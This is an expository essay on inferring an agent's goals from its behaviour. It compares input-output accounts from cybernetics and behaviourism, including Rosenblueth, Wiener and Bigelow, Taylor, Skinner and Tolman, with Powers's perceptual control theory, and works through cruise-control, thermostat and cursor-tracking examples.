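# Inferring an agent's goals from behaviour: input-output models and control models with an internal reference

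## What does it mean to say that an agent has a goal?

Goal inference means working out from the behaviour of an agent, which may be a person, animal, machine or computer program, what it is trying to achieve. Richard Kennaway, who wrote about control systems on the discussion site LessWrong, asked readers there, as an exercise, how they could find out someone's goals if they could not ask or would not believe the answer. Psychologists face this problem with animals and often with people. AI researchers face it too, because they want to detect goals that emerge in a system without anyone having specified them, as Rajcic and Søgaard note in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025).

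Inferring an agent's goal by watching what it does and asking what it might be working towards assumes that the agent is good at getting what it is after. By this method, a darts player who aims at the bullseye but always hits the wall would seem to be aiming at the wall. Even before watching the agent, we need to decide what we mean by "goal", because people who study goals use the word in at least three senses, which do not always refer to the same thing.

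A car with cruise control illustrates most of the terms needed to distinguish the two kinds of model. The device measures the car's speed, which is its input, and adjusts the throttle setting, which is its output. More generally, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, defined an output as any change that an object produces in its surroundings, and an input as any outside event that modifies the object. Hills, headwinds and a heavy trailer also affect the car's speed. Each is a disturbance, meaning any influence on the sensed variable other than the agent's own output.

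The device measures the speed and adjusts the throttle, which changes the speed. Its output therefore affects its input, making this a closed loop. If a timer opened and shut the throttle on a fixed schedule, whatever the speedometer showed, the loop would be open.

Two more terms refer to the inside of the device. The perception is the internal signal that stands for the sensed variable (here, an electrical signal that follows the speed of the wheels), and the word implies no awareness. The reference is the value that the agent acts to bring the perception to. A black-box model includes neither, because it describes only how outputs depend on inputs. Rosenblueth and his co-authors deliberately left out the interior. They contrasted their "behavioristic" method with a "functional" one, which studies an object's internal structure and treats its dealings with the surroundings as incidental.

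### Three meanings of the word

In the plainest sense, a goal is an end state that the behaviour reliably reaches. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, a 2026 study of lifelike patterns in a computer simulation called Lenia, reports a more exact definition that Heylighen proposed in 2023. On this definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it still ends up in the same state or pattern of states when something knocks it off course. Mathematicians call such a state or pattern an attractor.

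A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom, but Heylighen did not want to credit it with a goal. He therefore limited the idea to systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that a continuing flow of energy keeps going. The Lenia paper objects that this excludes its own simulated patterns, which meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness but have no obvious energy variable.

Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* retells a comparison William James made in 1890. Iron filings move to a magnet much as Romeo moves to Juliet, but the filings stop at a card placed in front of the magnet, while Romeo finds a way over a wall. Marken therefore argues that reaching an end is not enough to show purpose; the actions must also vary as needed to cancel whatever would have prevented that end.

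Control theory explains how an agent can do this, using "goal" in its second sense, to mean the reference itself. William T. Powers, who trained in physics and engineering, developed the psychological version of this idea, perceptual control theory. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) wrote, "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." On this account, the difference between the current reference and the current perception drives what the agent does, so no future state causes present action.

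A driver sets a cruise control's reference speed with a button, but people have no such button, as Cziko points out in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*. A speed-limit sign or a nervous passenger can give a driver information, but the driver may respond by slowing down, ignoring it, or speeding up to annoy the passenger. This is why Kennaway's question is hard. Powers held that an outsider observes a living creature's reference only indirectly, as the state in which the creature prefers to keep its inputs.

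In a third sense, used in economics and much of AI research, a goal is a utility function (or, in machine learning, a reward function), a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes or experiences so that the agent's behaviour makes sense as a way of getting high numbers. Rajcic and Søgaard quote a recent definition of this type from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises that function. For example, assuming that a mouse is maximising cheese lets us predict its turns in a maze if it keeps turning towards the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

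This definition doesn't require the function to exist anywhere inside the mouse. By contrast, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat goals as representations that an agent has and that control its behaviour. They also point out that the utility numbers have no meaning on their own. By a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, doubling every utility and adding ten leaves the preferences unchanged. So even a perfect record of an agent's choices would not fully determine the function.

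### One car, three answers

The three senses of "goal" agree for a car on cruise control on an easy road. In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulate a car with its speed set at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). When the car meets a 4-degree hill, it loses less than 1 metre per second and returns to the set speed about 20 seconds later. The end state and the reference are both 20 metres per second, and a utility function that penalises departures from that speed also fits the behaviour.

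On a steeper hill, with a slope of 7 degrees, gravity, drag and rolling resistance hold the car back with a force of about 2,270 newtons at 20 metres per second, by the figures in Murray and Åström's model. Full throttle in fourth gear delivers only about 2,110 newtons, so the car keeps slowing unless someone changes gear. An observer who had seen only this climb would have no reason to name 20 metres per second as the end state, because the car never reaches it. But the reference is still 20, and the throttle is wide open because of it.

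The utility function differs from the other two in another way. In *Explicit Fuel Optimal Speed Profiles for Heavy Trucks*, Fröberg, Hellström and Nielsen (2006) calculated how a truck should drive to burn the least fuel while keeping up a given average speed. On level road and gentle slopes, it should hold a constant speed. Someone watching a truck cross flat country therefore couldn't tell whether the goal was to hold that speed or to save fuel. On steep descents, the two goals lead to different driving. A truck driven to save fuel lets gravity speed it up and takes other stretches more slowly. If gravity would carry it past the speed limit, it slows down before the descent so that it brakes less.

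*Look-Ahead Control for Heavy Trucks to Minimize Trip Time and Fuel Consumption* (Hellström, Ivarsson and colleagues, 2007) describes a road test of such a truck, a 39-tonne Scania driven along the Swedish motorway between Södertälje and Norrköping. An onboard computer used a map of the road's slopes over the next 1,500 metres to calculate the speeds that would minimise fuel used plus a weighted amount for time taken. It sent new set speeds, between 79 and 89 kilometres an hour, to the truck's ordinary cruise controller and did not control the throttle directly. For comparison, the team drove the same route with the cruise controller fixed at 84, 85 or 86. On average, the trip times were almost identical, and the look-ahead drives used about 3.5% less fuel.

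The truck's goal depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is an end state, the two kinds of drive had nearly the same one, which was to reach the far end of the route at about the same time. If it is a reference, their goals differed, because the reference speed was constant in one kind of drive and kept changing in the other. If it is the quantity being minimised, the look-ahead computer's goal concerned fuel plus weighted time rather than a speed. I would not call any of these meanings wrong, but an observer who confuses them will misread the driving.

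### Three quantities called "error"

Engineers, experimenters and statisticians use the word "error" to mean different things. Suppose the car's reference is 20 metres per second and a hill has slowed it to 19.4. The control error is the reference minus the perception, r − p, which here is 0.6 metres per second. This quantity is inside the controller, which uses it to adjust the throttle.

Suppose also that an experimenter in the passenger seat thinks the car ought to be doing 18. To the experimenter, the car is going 1.4 too fast. The task error is this difference between what the agent achieves and the target the experimenter has in mind. Once the road levels out, the control error falls to zero, while the task error grows to 2 and stays there because nothing in the car acts to reduce it. Powers gives the example of a pilot who holds the artificial horizon above its centre mark while deliberately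 losing altitude. Anyone who assumes the pilot means to fly level will read the offset as a mistake.

Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of error falls between task error and control error. They defined it as the gap between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", so it depends on an observer's interpretation. If the observer has guessed the reference correctly and the agent senses its surroundings accurately, this gap matches the control error. If the guess is wrong, the gap is only a task error.

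To a statistician, the error is the residual, the part of the data that the model doesn't predict. Suppose someone records a car's throttle and the slope of the road over a long drive, then fits a straight line that predicts throttle from slope. Some of the throttle's movement won't fit the line, perhaps because the wind picked up or the car took on passengers. This residual depends on the model as much as on the car. Adding wind speed to the model will probably shrink the residuals, even though the car's behaviour hasn't changed.

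### The candle and the thermostat

The choice between accounts of an agent's goal matters mainly because two accounts can fit everything the agent has done so far and still lead to different predictions about what it will do when conditions change. Kennaway gives a simple example of this using a thermostat and a candle.

A thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and it is 10 degrees outside. The room has stayed between 20 and 21 degrees for months, and anyone would say that the system's goal is to keep it there. Then someone places a candle near the thermostat, which makes the thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The heating now stays off until the thermostat cools to 20 degrees, and by then the room is at 15. The room settles between 15 and 16 degrees, while the thermostat stays between 20 and 21. The heating seems to the people in the room to have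 failed, but it is still controlling the variable it senses, which is the temperature at the thermostat.

The descriptions "it keeps the room at 20 to 21" and "it keeps its own sensor at 20 to 21" fitted the old records equally well. With the candle lit, the first description is wrong by 5 degrees. A utility function based on the comfort of the people in the room does even worse, since it predicts more heating as they get colder. A black-box model that predicts the heating from the weather also fails, because the heating has changed and the outdoor temperature has not. If the room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air outside, it now needs only about half as much heat as before.

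Rajcic and Søgaard would see a general problem here. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always split a goal more finely. They conclude that goal-directedness is only a matter of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property that one can measure. The candle suggests a more modest conclusion, at least for simple agents, because "warm room" and "warm sensor" are rival descriptions of this kind and an easy experiment tells them apart. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument has more force where nobody has found such an experiment.

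The candle example is not an objection to black-box models in general, because a model that used the thermostat's own temperature as the input and whether the heating was on as the output would have predicted the cold room correctly. But the old records gave no reason to choose that input over the temperature of the room, because the two had always risen and fallen together. The thermostat's behaviour showed which temperature it was holding steady only when a disturbance, the candle, made the two differ.

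## How do input-output methods find purpose in behaviour?

In 1943 many scientists distrusted the word "purpose" because it suggested a final cause, a future event that somehow brings about the things leading up to it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to make the word respectable again. Their paper grew out of a wartime project, recounted in Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between the current state and an intended one. The three thought an observer could recognise purpose by comparing an object's inputs with its outputs, without opening it up.

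### Sorting behaviour from the outside

Their classification first divides behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its own output, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. A bird's soaring flight is also passive, because the bird uses energy that stays in the air around it.

Active behaviour is either purposeful or random, and machines can show either kind. People design roulette wheels to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed toward a particular final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun works just as well when fired at random. By contrast, the paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

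Purposeful behaviour divides again by whether signals from the goal guide the object while it is moving. The torpedo receives such signals all the way to its target. A snake striking at a frog probably doesn't, because nerve impulses could hardly get from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to change the strike. The authors call only the guided kind "teleological", but they still count the snake's strike as purposeful. This seems to clash with their remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They probably meant that signals from the goal are necessary at some point, and the snake gets them before it strikes.

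Guided behaviour may also be predictive. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The paper calls this first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

An observer can easily do this sorting from the outside for the cat, by comparing its path with the mouse's. The snake is harder, because the argument about nerve impulses concerns what happens inside the snake. An experimenter could get round this by jerking the frog away just after the strike began, to see whether the snake's head followed.

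The paper's medical example also depends on information beyond the observed movements. A patient with a damaged cerebellum (a part of the brain at the back of the skull) seems normal at rest. But when asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the patient swings the hand more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. A machine that chases a moving light and overshoots it behaves in much the same way, so the paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Here, outward behaviour led to a hypothesis about the inside. But the authors knew that the patient was trying to drink because someone had asked the patient to. The final condition never came about, and they could not have identified it from the swinging hand alone.

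Another passage in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" fits the method even less well. After admitting that the words "may be interpreted" are vague, the paper defends the idea of purpose by appealing to voluntary action, where it calls purpose "a physiological fact" and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. When we decide to drink from a glass, we choose the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain produces movement without setting off any purpose, and the paper suggests that this is why physiologists had largely failed to explain voluntary activity. If that is right, purpose is a fact about the body that an observer interpreting behaviour can get wrong, and a method that leaves out the interior can't check it directly.

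### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a still object with things moving around it, such as a rock in a stream, is behaving. Taylor also noticed that the paper he was criticising describes a goal as a "definite correlation" with another object or event without defining "correlation". In ordinary use, the word can mean any relation between two things, and wherever an object ends up, it will be in some relation to something.

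So the definition may count too many things as purposeful. The behaviourist Albert Weiss had already supplied a good test case, which Clark Hull quotes in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937). Practically every raindrop eventually reaches the ocean, so one could say that reaching the ocean is its purpose. Weiss thought that talk of purposive behaviour meant little more than this. Rosenblueth and his co-authors can exclude the raindrop because gravity supplies the energy, which makes its behaviour passive. But a wind-up toy car has its own spring. If it rolls across the floor and stops against the wall, it has actively reached a definite relation to another object. They would presumably answer, as they did about the clock, that there is no specific final condition towards which its movement "strives", but the definition was supposed to explain words like "strives".

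The journal printed Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply directly after Taylor's comments. Cziko quotes their best-known example in *The Engineering of Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*. A car is following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether it was driven by a human being or by suitable mechanical sense organs and controls.

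This is persuasive about the steering, since the same account of how the car turns when the man turns applies to both. But the example starts with the purpose already given. Until the last few metres, a driver who wants to run the man down may follow the same path as one who wants to offer him a lift. To tell them apart, an observer would have to wait for the end or get the man to stop, and then see what the car did.

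In a rejoinder in the same volume, Taylor granted that the reply had cleared up some difficulties and accepted the criticism that he had not said what he meant by purpose. He then explained it in terms of desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also remarked that agents don't need to watch their own behaviour to know what they are trying to do. He suspected that anyone who identifies a machine's goal is tacitly relying on a human purpose, which is a fair worry about the torpedo, since what people use torpedoes for is well known.

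Two decades later, Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that Taylor and similar critics had mainly attacked "black box" assumptions and the choice of the word "teleological". Both sides had largely accepted the concept of feedback intuitively. They disagreed about whether one could identify a system's purpose without looking inside it.

### Looking for something that is not there

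The 1943 definition also leaves out some behaviour that is plainly purposeful. It describes a goal as a relation to another object or event, but the object may not exist. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the example of Diogenes, who could have looked for an honest man even if there had been no honest men. His search could then neither end in a relation to an honest man nor be guided by signals from the goal.

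B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the mid-twentieth century, describes an experiment with a pigeon in *Operant Behavior*, a chapter of the 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior*. The experimenter trains the pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of a box by rewarding it with food, then removes the spot once the habit is well established. The bird keeps returning to the same place, raises its head, cocks its eye and may even give a weak peck. It seems to be searching for the spot.

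Skinner's explanation uses only the past. Food used to follow the sight of the spot, so seeing the spot had become rewarding in itself and had strengthened the movements that brought the bird to where it could see it. Those movements continue for a while after the spot has gone. Similarly, a man looking for his glasses opens drawers and looks under magazines because doing so has turned up glasses before. In general, Skinner explains people's actions by the consequences that followed similar behaviour in the past, rather than by the consequences that will follow.

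In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) listed the claim that behaviourism has no place for purpose among common mistakes about it. In a line from the book that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he called operant behaviour, which becomes more or less likely depending on its consequences, "the very field of purpose and intention". On this view, a purpose is a way of referring to whatever controls the behaviour, and one can't find it by looking more closely at the behaviour itself.

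A man walking down the street to post a letter may walk exactly like a man on another errand. Before he reaches the postbox, an observer can tell what he is doing only from having seen similar walks end there. Asking him does not settle the question either. He may say he is going to post a letter, and then post it, even though he is walking mainly because he has met someone important to him on that route before. Skinner treats his answer as a prediction based on long experience of himself, which may be better informed than other people's predictions but is not different in kind.

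This helps an observer who doesn't trust what the agent says. But the evidence now lies in the agent's past, and an observer meeting the agent for the first time has no record of that. The account also depends heavily on what counts as "similar" behaviour. If Diogenes has never found an honest man, it must explain his search by the success of other kinds of searching. With a loose enough definition of "similar", an observer could find a suitable past for almost anything an agent does, and the account would then predict very little.

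Skinner's own work shows that inferring goals from outcomes can be misleading. When an experimenter gave pigeons a little food every fifteen seconds, whatever they were doing, some of them began turning sharply to one side, hopping from foot to foot, or bowing and scraping. The food had strengthened whatever each bird happened to be doing when it arrived. The food therefore explains why a pigeon hops, but the hopping does nothing to produce the food. Someone who saw a pigeon hop and then get fed would naturally suppose that it hopped to get food, but could discover the mistake by preventing the hopping and seeing that the food still came.

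Edward Tolman, another behaviourist, thought that purpose could be observed in behaviour itself. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits him with being the first to recognise that psychologists had to make the concepts of purpose and knowledge open to experiment in order to understand animals. In a 1925 article, Tolman noted that a rat learning a maze or an animal escaping from a puzzle box shows "a certain persistence until character", and he defined purpose as this persistence. The test was to change the circumstances slightly, for example by moving an obstacle, and see whether the animal readjusted to reach the same end.

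*Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), a philosophy dissertation, condenses the idea into a formula that it attributes to Tolman and the philosopher Stephen Pepper. Under this formula, an agent acts with purpose G if and only if it persists until G and is "docile" with respect to G. An agent persists until G if, when its first response doesn't lead to G, it keeps varying its responses until one does. "Docile" here means teachable. For example, a rat that finds a shorter way to the food will come to use it.

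Tolman's approach changes what the experimenter records. The notebook entry is "reached the food", whichever muscles the rat used. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie remarked that researchers interested in movements and researchers interested in reaching goals were doing fundamentally different kinds of work, often without realising it. Tolman held that purpose was a feature of behaviour on this larger scale. According to a review of his 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, he thought nobody could yet work it out from the underlying physics and physiology. This gave him a reason to study behaviour from the outside that did not depend on any dislike of the mind. Powers later placed both Tolman and the 1943 paper in the middle ground between Skinner and the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who wrote freely about people's higher motives.

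### The same end by different routes

Tolman credited the idea of an objective definition to Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher who had set out to study purpose as "an objective phenomenon" in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). Taylor thought Perry's article reviewed practically the same thesis as Rosenblueth and Wiener's, and the article even used the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to make this thesis precise.

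Richard Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal under many circumstances by different chains of causes. The wider the range of circumstances, the more plastic the behaviour, and an observer can estimate that range from past trials without knowing the mechanism. Ernest Nagel emphasised compensation. Body temperature, for example, stays nearly constant because changes in one part of the body offset disturbances that would otherwise shift it.

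Gerd Sommerhoff, who worked on the theory of living systems, described goal-directed action mathematically. As *A Sharper Image* (2020) presents it, an action is directed towards a goal G only if, at some moment during the action, there is a variable e in the environment and a variable a in the action such that G will follow only if f(a, e) = 0, where f is some function of the two. Suppose a torpedo is running towards a stationary ship, e is the ship's compass bearing from the torpedo, and a is the torpedo's heading. Ignoring currents, the torpedo will hit only if a − e = 0, so if the ship is at 40 degrees, the torpedo must steer 40. A single match could be luck, so it matters that the torpedo would have steered 70 if the ship had been at 70.

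A marble in a bowl seems to pass this test too, because the force on it at each position is the one needed to return it to the bottom. Sommerhoff and Nagel therefore required the two variables to be independent, meaning that any value of one could occur with any value of the other at the same moment. The marble fails this requirement because gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the force at every position. The torpedo meets it, since its heading stops matching the ship's bearing whenever the ship moves off, and the mismatch lasts until the rudder has brought the torpedo round. An observer can see this from the outside, which makes the requirement a real improvement on saying that the torpedo "strives".

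It still doesn't show which goal the torpedo has. If the torpedo steers by sound, it is heading for both the ship and the noise of the ship's propellers, and the same equation describes both as long as they are in the same place. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German acoustic torpedoes. Like the candle next to the thermostat, the noisemakers separated two possible goals that had always coincided.

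Researchers still use these criteria. *Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 paper on goals in biology, lists persistence, described as working towards a goal for an extended period despite difficulties, and plasticity, which includes reaching the goal from different starting points. It also lists the ability to store and process information, which is harder to establish without some idea of what is happening inside the system. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, also from 2026, applies persistence and adaptation to artificial systems, and its version of adaptation includes changing the goals themselves when necessary. This makes the observer's job much harder, because a system that stops pursuing a goal may have failed to persist, or it may have adapted by taking up another.

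In 1976 the philosopher Andrew Woodfield divided theories of purpose into two types. Externalist theories hold that the outward form of behaviour is enough to identify and explain it as goal-directed. Internalist theories hold that one must also refer to processes inside the agent. Tolman's persistence and Sommerhoff's equation fit the externalist type, while Taylor's beliefs and desires and the reference in a control model fit the internalist type. The 1943 paper is externalist in its method but sounds internalist when it calls a voluntary purpose a physiological fact. Skinner is harder to place because he avoided referring to processes inside the agent but also didn't think the form of the present behaviour was enough.

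### The case for leaving the box closed

One advantage of the external approach is that its data are public, so two people who disagree about why a rat turned left can still agree that it did. The approach also works for agents built of completely different materials. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that a television receiver scans a picture point by point, while the human eye takes it in at once with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods. Machines and animals have little in common internally, but the same description of behaviour can apply to both.

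An observer can often predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism that produces it. Skinner reports that pigeons fed at irregular intervals, averaging five minutes, kept responding for as long as fifteen hours. They made two or three responses a second and never paused for longer than fifteen or twenty seconds. This regularity is enough to predict what a pigeon will do, although control theorists later interpreted some records of lever pressing very differently.

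W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who became one of the main theorists of cybernetics, made a more general argument, set out in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* (Drack and Pouvreau, 2015). He argued that living systems are too complex for an experimenter to know completely, so the sensible aim is a simplified description that is complete in itself and good enough for the purpose at hand. Ashby's descriptions could include memory, because they gave a system's next state as a function of its present state and its input. An observer can often infer these states from the outside. If a vending machine does nothing after the first coin and delivers a drink after the second, it must somehow register the first coin. The observer can conclude this without knowing whether the machine uses a lever or a microchip.

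Drack and Pouvreau say that the method gives up detailed knowledge of the inner organisation and offers only qualitative hypotheses about it. Guthrie had an example of when this matters. If we succeed in starting a boat's engine, it seems enough to say that we meant to, but if it won't start, we begin to talk about the mechanism. The car that couldn't keep to its cruise-control setting on the 7-degree hill is like the engine that won't start, and a description limited to inputs and outputs has no term for that setting. Wiener's own diagram of a control system did include a term for the setting, or reference, though Powers objected that the diagram made it look like an input from outside.

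## How does a control model represent a purpose?

A control model represents an agent's purpose as a quantity inside the agent, the reference r, and two short equations show how that quantity affects behaviour. Suppose someone is using a control stick to move a cursor up and down a screen while a computer also pushes the cursor about. Let p be the cursor's height as the person sees it, in millimetres above the middle of the screen. Part of that height comes from the stick (the output, o) and part from the computer (the disturbance, d):

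p = o + d

This equation describes the apparatus and would be true whoever held the stick. The other equation describes the person:

o = G(r − p)

Here r is the height at which the person wants to see the cursor. The control error, r − p, drives the output. The loop gain, G, is how many millimetres of correction the person makes for each millimetre of error.

Neither equation gives an answer on its own, because o depends on p and p depends on o. Putting the second into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d, and gathering the p terms on one side gives p(1 + G) = G·r + d. So

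p = (G·r + d)/(1 + G)

and, since o = p − d,

o = G(r − d)/(1 + G)

Suppose the gain is 30, the person wants the cursor at 10, and the computer is pushing it up by 5. Then p = 305/31, or about 9.84, and o = 150/31, or about 4.84. The person supplies nearly all of the missing 5 millimetres, leaving an error of about 0.16. That error, multiplied by 30, keeps the stick where it is. If the error vanished, the output would fall to zero and the cursor would drop back to 5.

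*A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960), the first published statement of the theory, described this leftover error as just large enough to keep the output at the level needed. Some controllers eliminate the error by letting the output keep building up as long as any error remains. That is how the simulated car on the 4-degree hill returned fully to its set speed.

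Changing the disturbance and the reference one at a time shows what each of them does.

| | r | d | p | o | r − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 9.84 | 4.84 | 0.16 |
| Disturbance falls by 10 | 10 | −5 | 9.52 | 14.52 | 0.48 |
| Reference rises by 10 | 20 | 5 | 19.52 | 14.52 | 0.48 |

When the disturbance falls by 10, the output rises by 9.68 to compensate, so the cursor drops by only about a third of a millimetre. When the reference rises by 10, the cursor rises by 9.68. Perception follows the reference because the output offsets changes in the disturbance.

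The stick ends up in the same place in the last two rows, so someone who watched only the person's hand could not tell whether the person had changed their mind about where the cursor should be or was counteracting the computer's effect on the cursor. They would have to look at the cursor to find out.

*The Dispute Over Control Theory* (Powers, 1993) gives a more practical example. A supervisor tells a boiler attendant to keep the steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch. The gauge shows the current pressure but not the target. The pressure may drop because someone in another building has started a machine, the fuel is poorer than usual, or the furnace's blower has slowed down. The attendant cannot see any of these causes but still keeps the needle near 300 by adjusting the burner.

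Powers thought that the psychology of his time could not explain this, because each of its main traditions accounted for only one of the two independent quantities in the loop. Stimulus-response theories placed the cause of behaviour outside the agent and so dealt with disturbances. Theories in which the brain sends commands to the muscles dealt with something like a reference, but a command worked out in advance cannot cancel an unforeseen drop in pressure. This criticism is slightly unfair to the second group, since a planner could check the gauge every few seconds and issue a new command, but the gauge and the commands would then affect each other, which is again a closed loop.

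### Starting without a reference

The equation for the person with the stick assumes that the person is a control system. In his 1978 paper, Powers wanted to avoid plugging in his conclusion "where the premises are supposed to go", so he began with something that a strict behaviourist could accept. The organism is only a connection between an input quantity and an output quantity, both of which an outsider can measure:

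output = f(input)

input = g(output) + h(disturbance)

The agent function, f, is whatever rule the organism follows. The feedback function, g, is the physical rule by which its output affects its input, and h is the rule by which outside events affect the same input. All three may be nonlinear. To find what happens to a small change in the input after one trip round the loop, Powers multiplied the change in output per unit of input by the change in input per unit of output. He then sorted the possible relations between agent and environment by this product.

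If the result is zero because the output has no effect on the input, there is no feedback. An outside event changes the input, which changes the output. This is the classical stimulus-response account, a special case of Powers's analysis. To apply it to a real animal, one would have to show that the animal's behaviour doesn't affect the stimuli reaching its senses, which Powers believed to be impossible in any normal circumstance.

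Very fast movements look like an exception. The neurobiologist William Calvin argued that hammering and throwing are over too quickly for feedback to correct them, so the brain must plan them fully in advance. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a simple test. A participant throws a tennis ball underarm at a target about 15 feet away, and someone pulls an elastic band attached to the thrower's wrist after the throw has begun. Cziko reports that the pull has little effect on accuracy relative to its strength, and concludes that the thrower corrects the movement during the throw. But he gives no measurements, and a tensed arm would resist the pull somewhat even without sensory feedback.

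Feedback is positive when an agent's output adds to the effect of a disturbance. If 50% of any change in the input comes back after one trip round the loop, the output adds as much as the disturbance. If 90% comes back, the output adds nine times as much, and if 99% comes back, it adds 99 times as much. If the whole change comes back, the output keeps growing or goes into ever larger swings. Because muscles tire and surroundings change, an animal that relied on positive feedback could hardly keep the feedback within the narrow range where it is both useful and safe. Powers therefore expected such animals to be rare.

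If the output opposes the effect of the disturbance, the feedback is negative, as it was with the cursor. (G is the loop gain without the minus sign Powers gives it in this case.) With a gain of 30, the agent cancels all but about 3% (1/31) of a steady disturbance. Powers argued that most behaviour must be of this kind. What animals do nearly always affects what they sense, and they react strongly to small changes, so the gain must be large. A large positive gain would make them unstable, which they usually aren't, so the gain must be negative. Negative feedback is therefore likely in general, though Powers agreed that only detailed investigation could settle any particular case.

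Instead of the reference, Powers used the value at which the input settles when there is no disturbance. For the cursor, this value is 300/31, or about 9.68, close to the person's reference of 10. An observer can therefore estimate the reference well without access to the person's mind, but only if the gain is high. With a gain of 1, the undisturbed cursor would settle at 5, halfway between the reference and the middle of the screen, and the observer would get the goal badly wrong.

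### Why the agent and the environment cannot take turns

Powers's 1978 analysis is "quasi-static", meaning it treats quantities that take time to change as if they adjusted to one another at once. We do the same when we say that one end of a lever goes up as the other goes down. A real lever bends a little, takes a moment to respond, and bounces off its support if someone jerks it hard enough, but we can ignore these effects at ordinary speeds.

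We assume that after any disturbance, the control loop formed by the agent and its surroundings settles quickly compared with the events we are interested in. How quickly depends on the behaviour. In 1960, Powers and his co-authors suggested ignoring anything shorter than a tenth of a second for some human control systems, and anything shorter than several days for others. The method can't predict how someone will perform near the limit of their speed, or whether an engineer's new design will be stable. Psychologists have an easier job than engineers because they can already see that the person they are studying has stable control.

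Following the loop one step at a time works only if the gain is less than 1, which is too weak to control anything well. In this approach, the person sees the cursor and responds, the response moves the cursor, and the person then responds to the new position. With the numbers used above, the error grows at each step. If the stick starts at zero, the cursor is at 5 and the error is 5, so the output becomes 150. That puts the cursor at 155, so the error is now −145 and the next output is −4,350. The output after that is 130,650.

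The calculation goes wrong because it lets the output jump all the way to its newly calculated value at each step, which no hand can do. Making the steps shorter does not help if the output can still jump like this. Powers corrected the calculation by moving the output only a fraction of the way towards the new value at each step. With a gain of 30, the best fraction is 1/31. The first step then takes the output from 0 to 150/31, or about 4.84, and it stays there because this is the solution we found for the two equations. A somewhat larger fraction makes the output overshoot and then settle. At 2/31 it swings back and forth for ever, and above that the swings grow.

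A control system can have slow muscles and still settle quickly as a whole. Even with a delay, it can reach equilibrium in a single reaction time if it has the right slowing factor. Powers made this point in a message in *Objections to PCT Answered*, a collection from the International Association for Perceptual Control Theory, to answer the belief that a control system with a delay can't settle quickly. He partly blamed Ashby for that belief.

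### What a control system controls

Powers summed up his analysis by saying that control systems control their input, not their output. In the cursor example, the input stays within half a millimetre of the reference while the output varies as needed to keep it there. If a driver holds a steady speed, we can predict how long a journey will take but, as Cziko points out, not how much fuel the car will use, because the fuel must vary with every hill and headwind.

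Powers used "output" to mean the immediate physical effect of a system's own action, such as the heat from a furnace. Engineers often use the word for whatever the customer wants controlled, so an engineer might object that a thermostat's output is the room temperature, which people buy it to control. This is partly a disagreement about words. In a camera with automatic exposure, the output in Powers's sense is the opening of the iris, which changes with the scene, and the system controls the amount of light falling on the photocell.

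But the disagreement is about more than words, as the candle next to the thermostat showed. Engineers protect a thermostat's sensor from anything that would make its reading differ from the temperature the customer cares about, so in practice it doesn't matter whether we say the device controls its input or the room's temperature. Nobody has arranged an animal's senses to register what an observer cares about, so the observer has to distinguish between controlling an input and controlling something in the environment.

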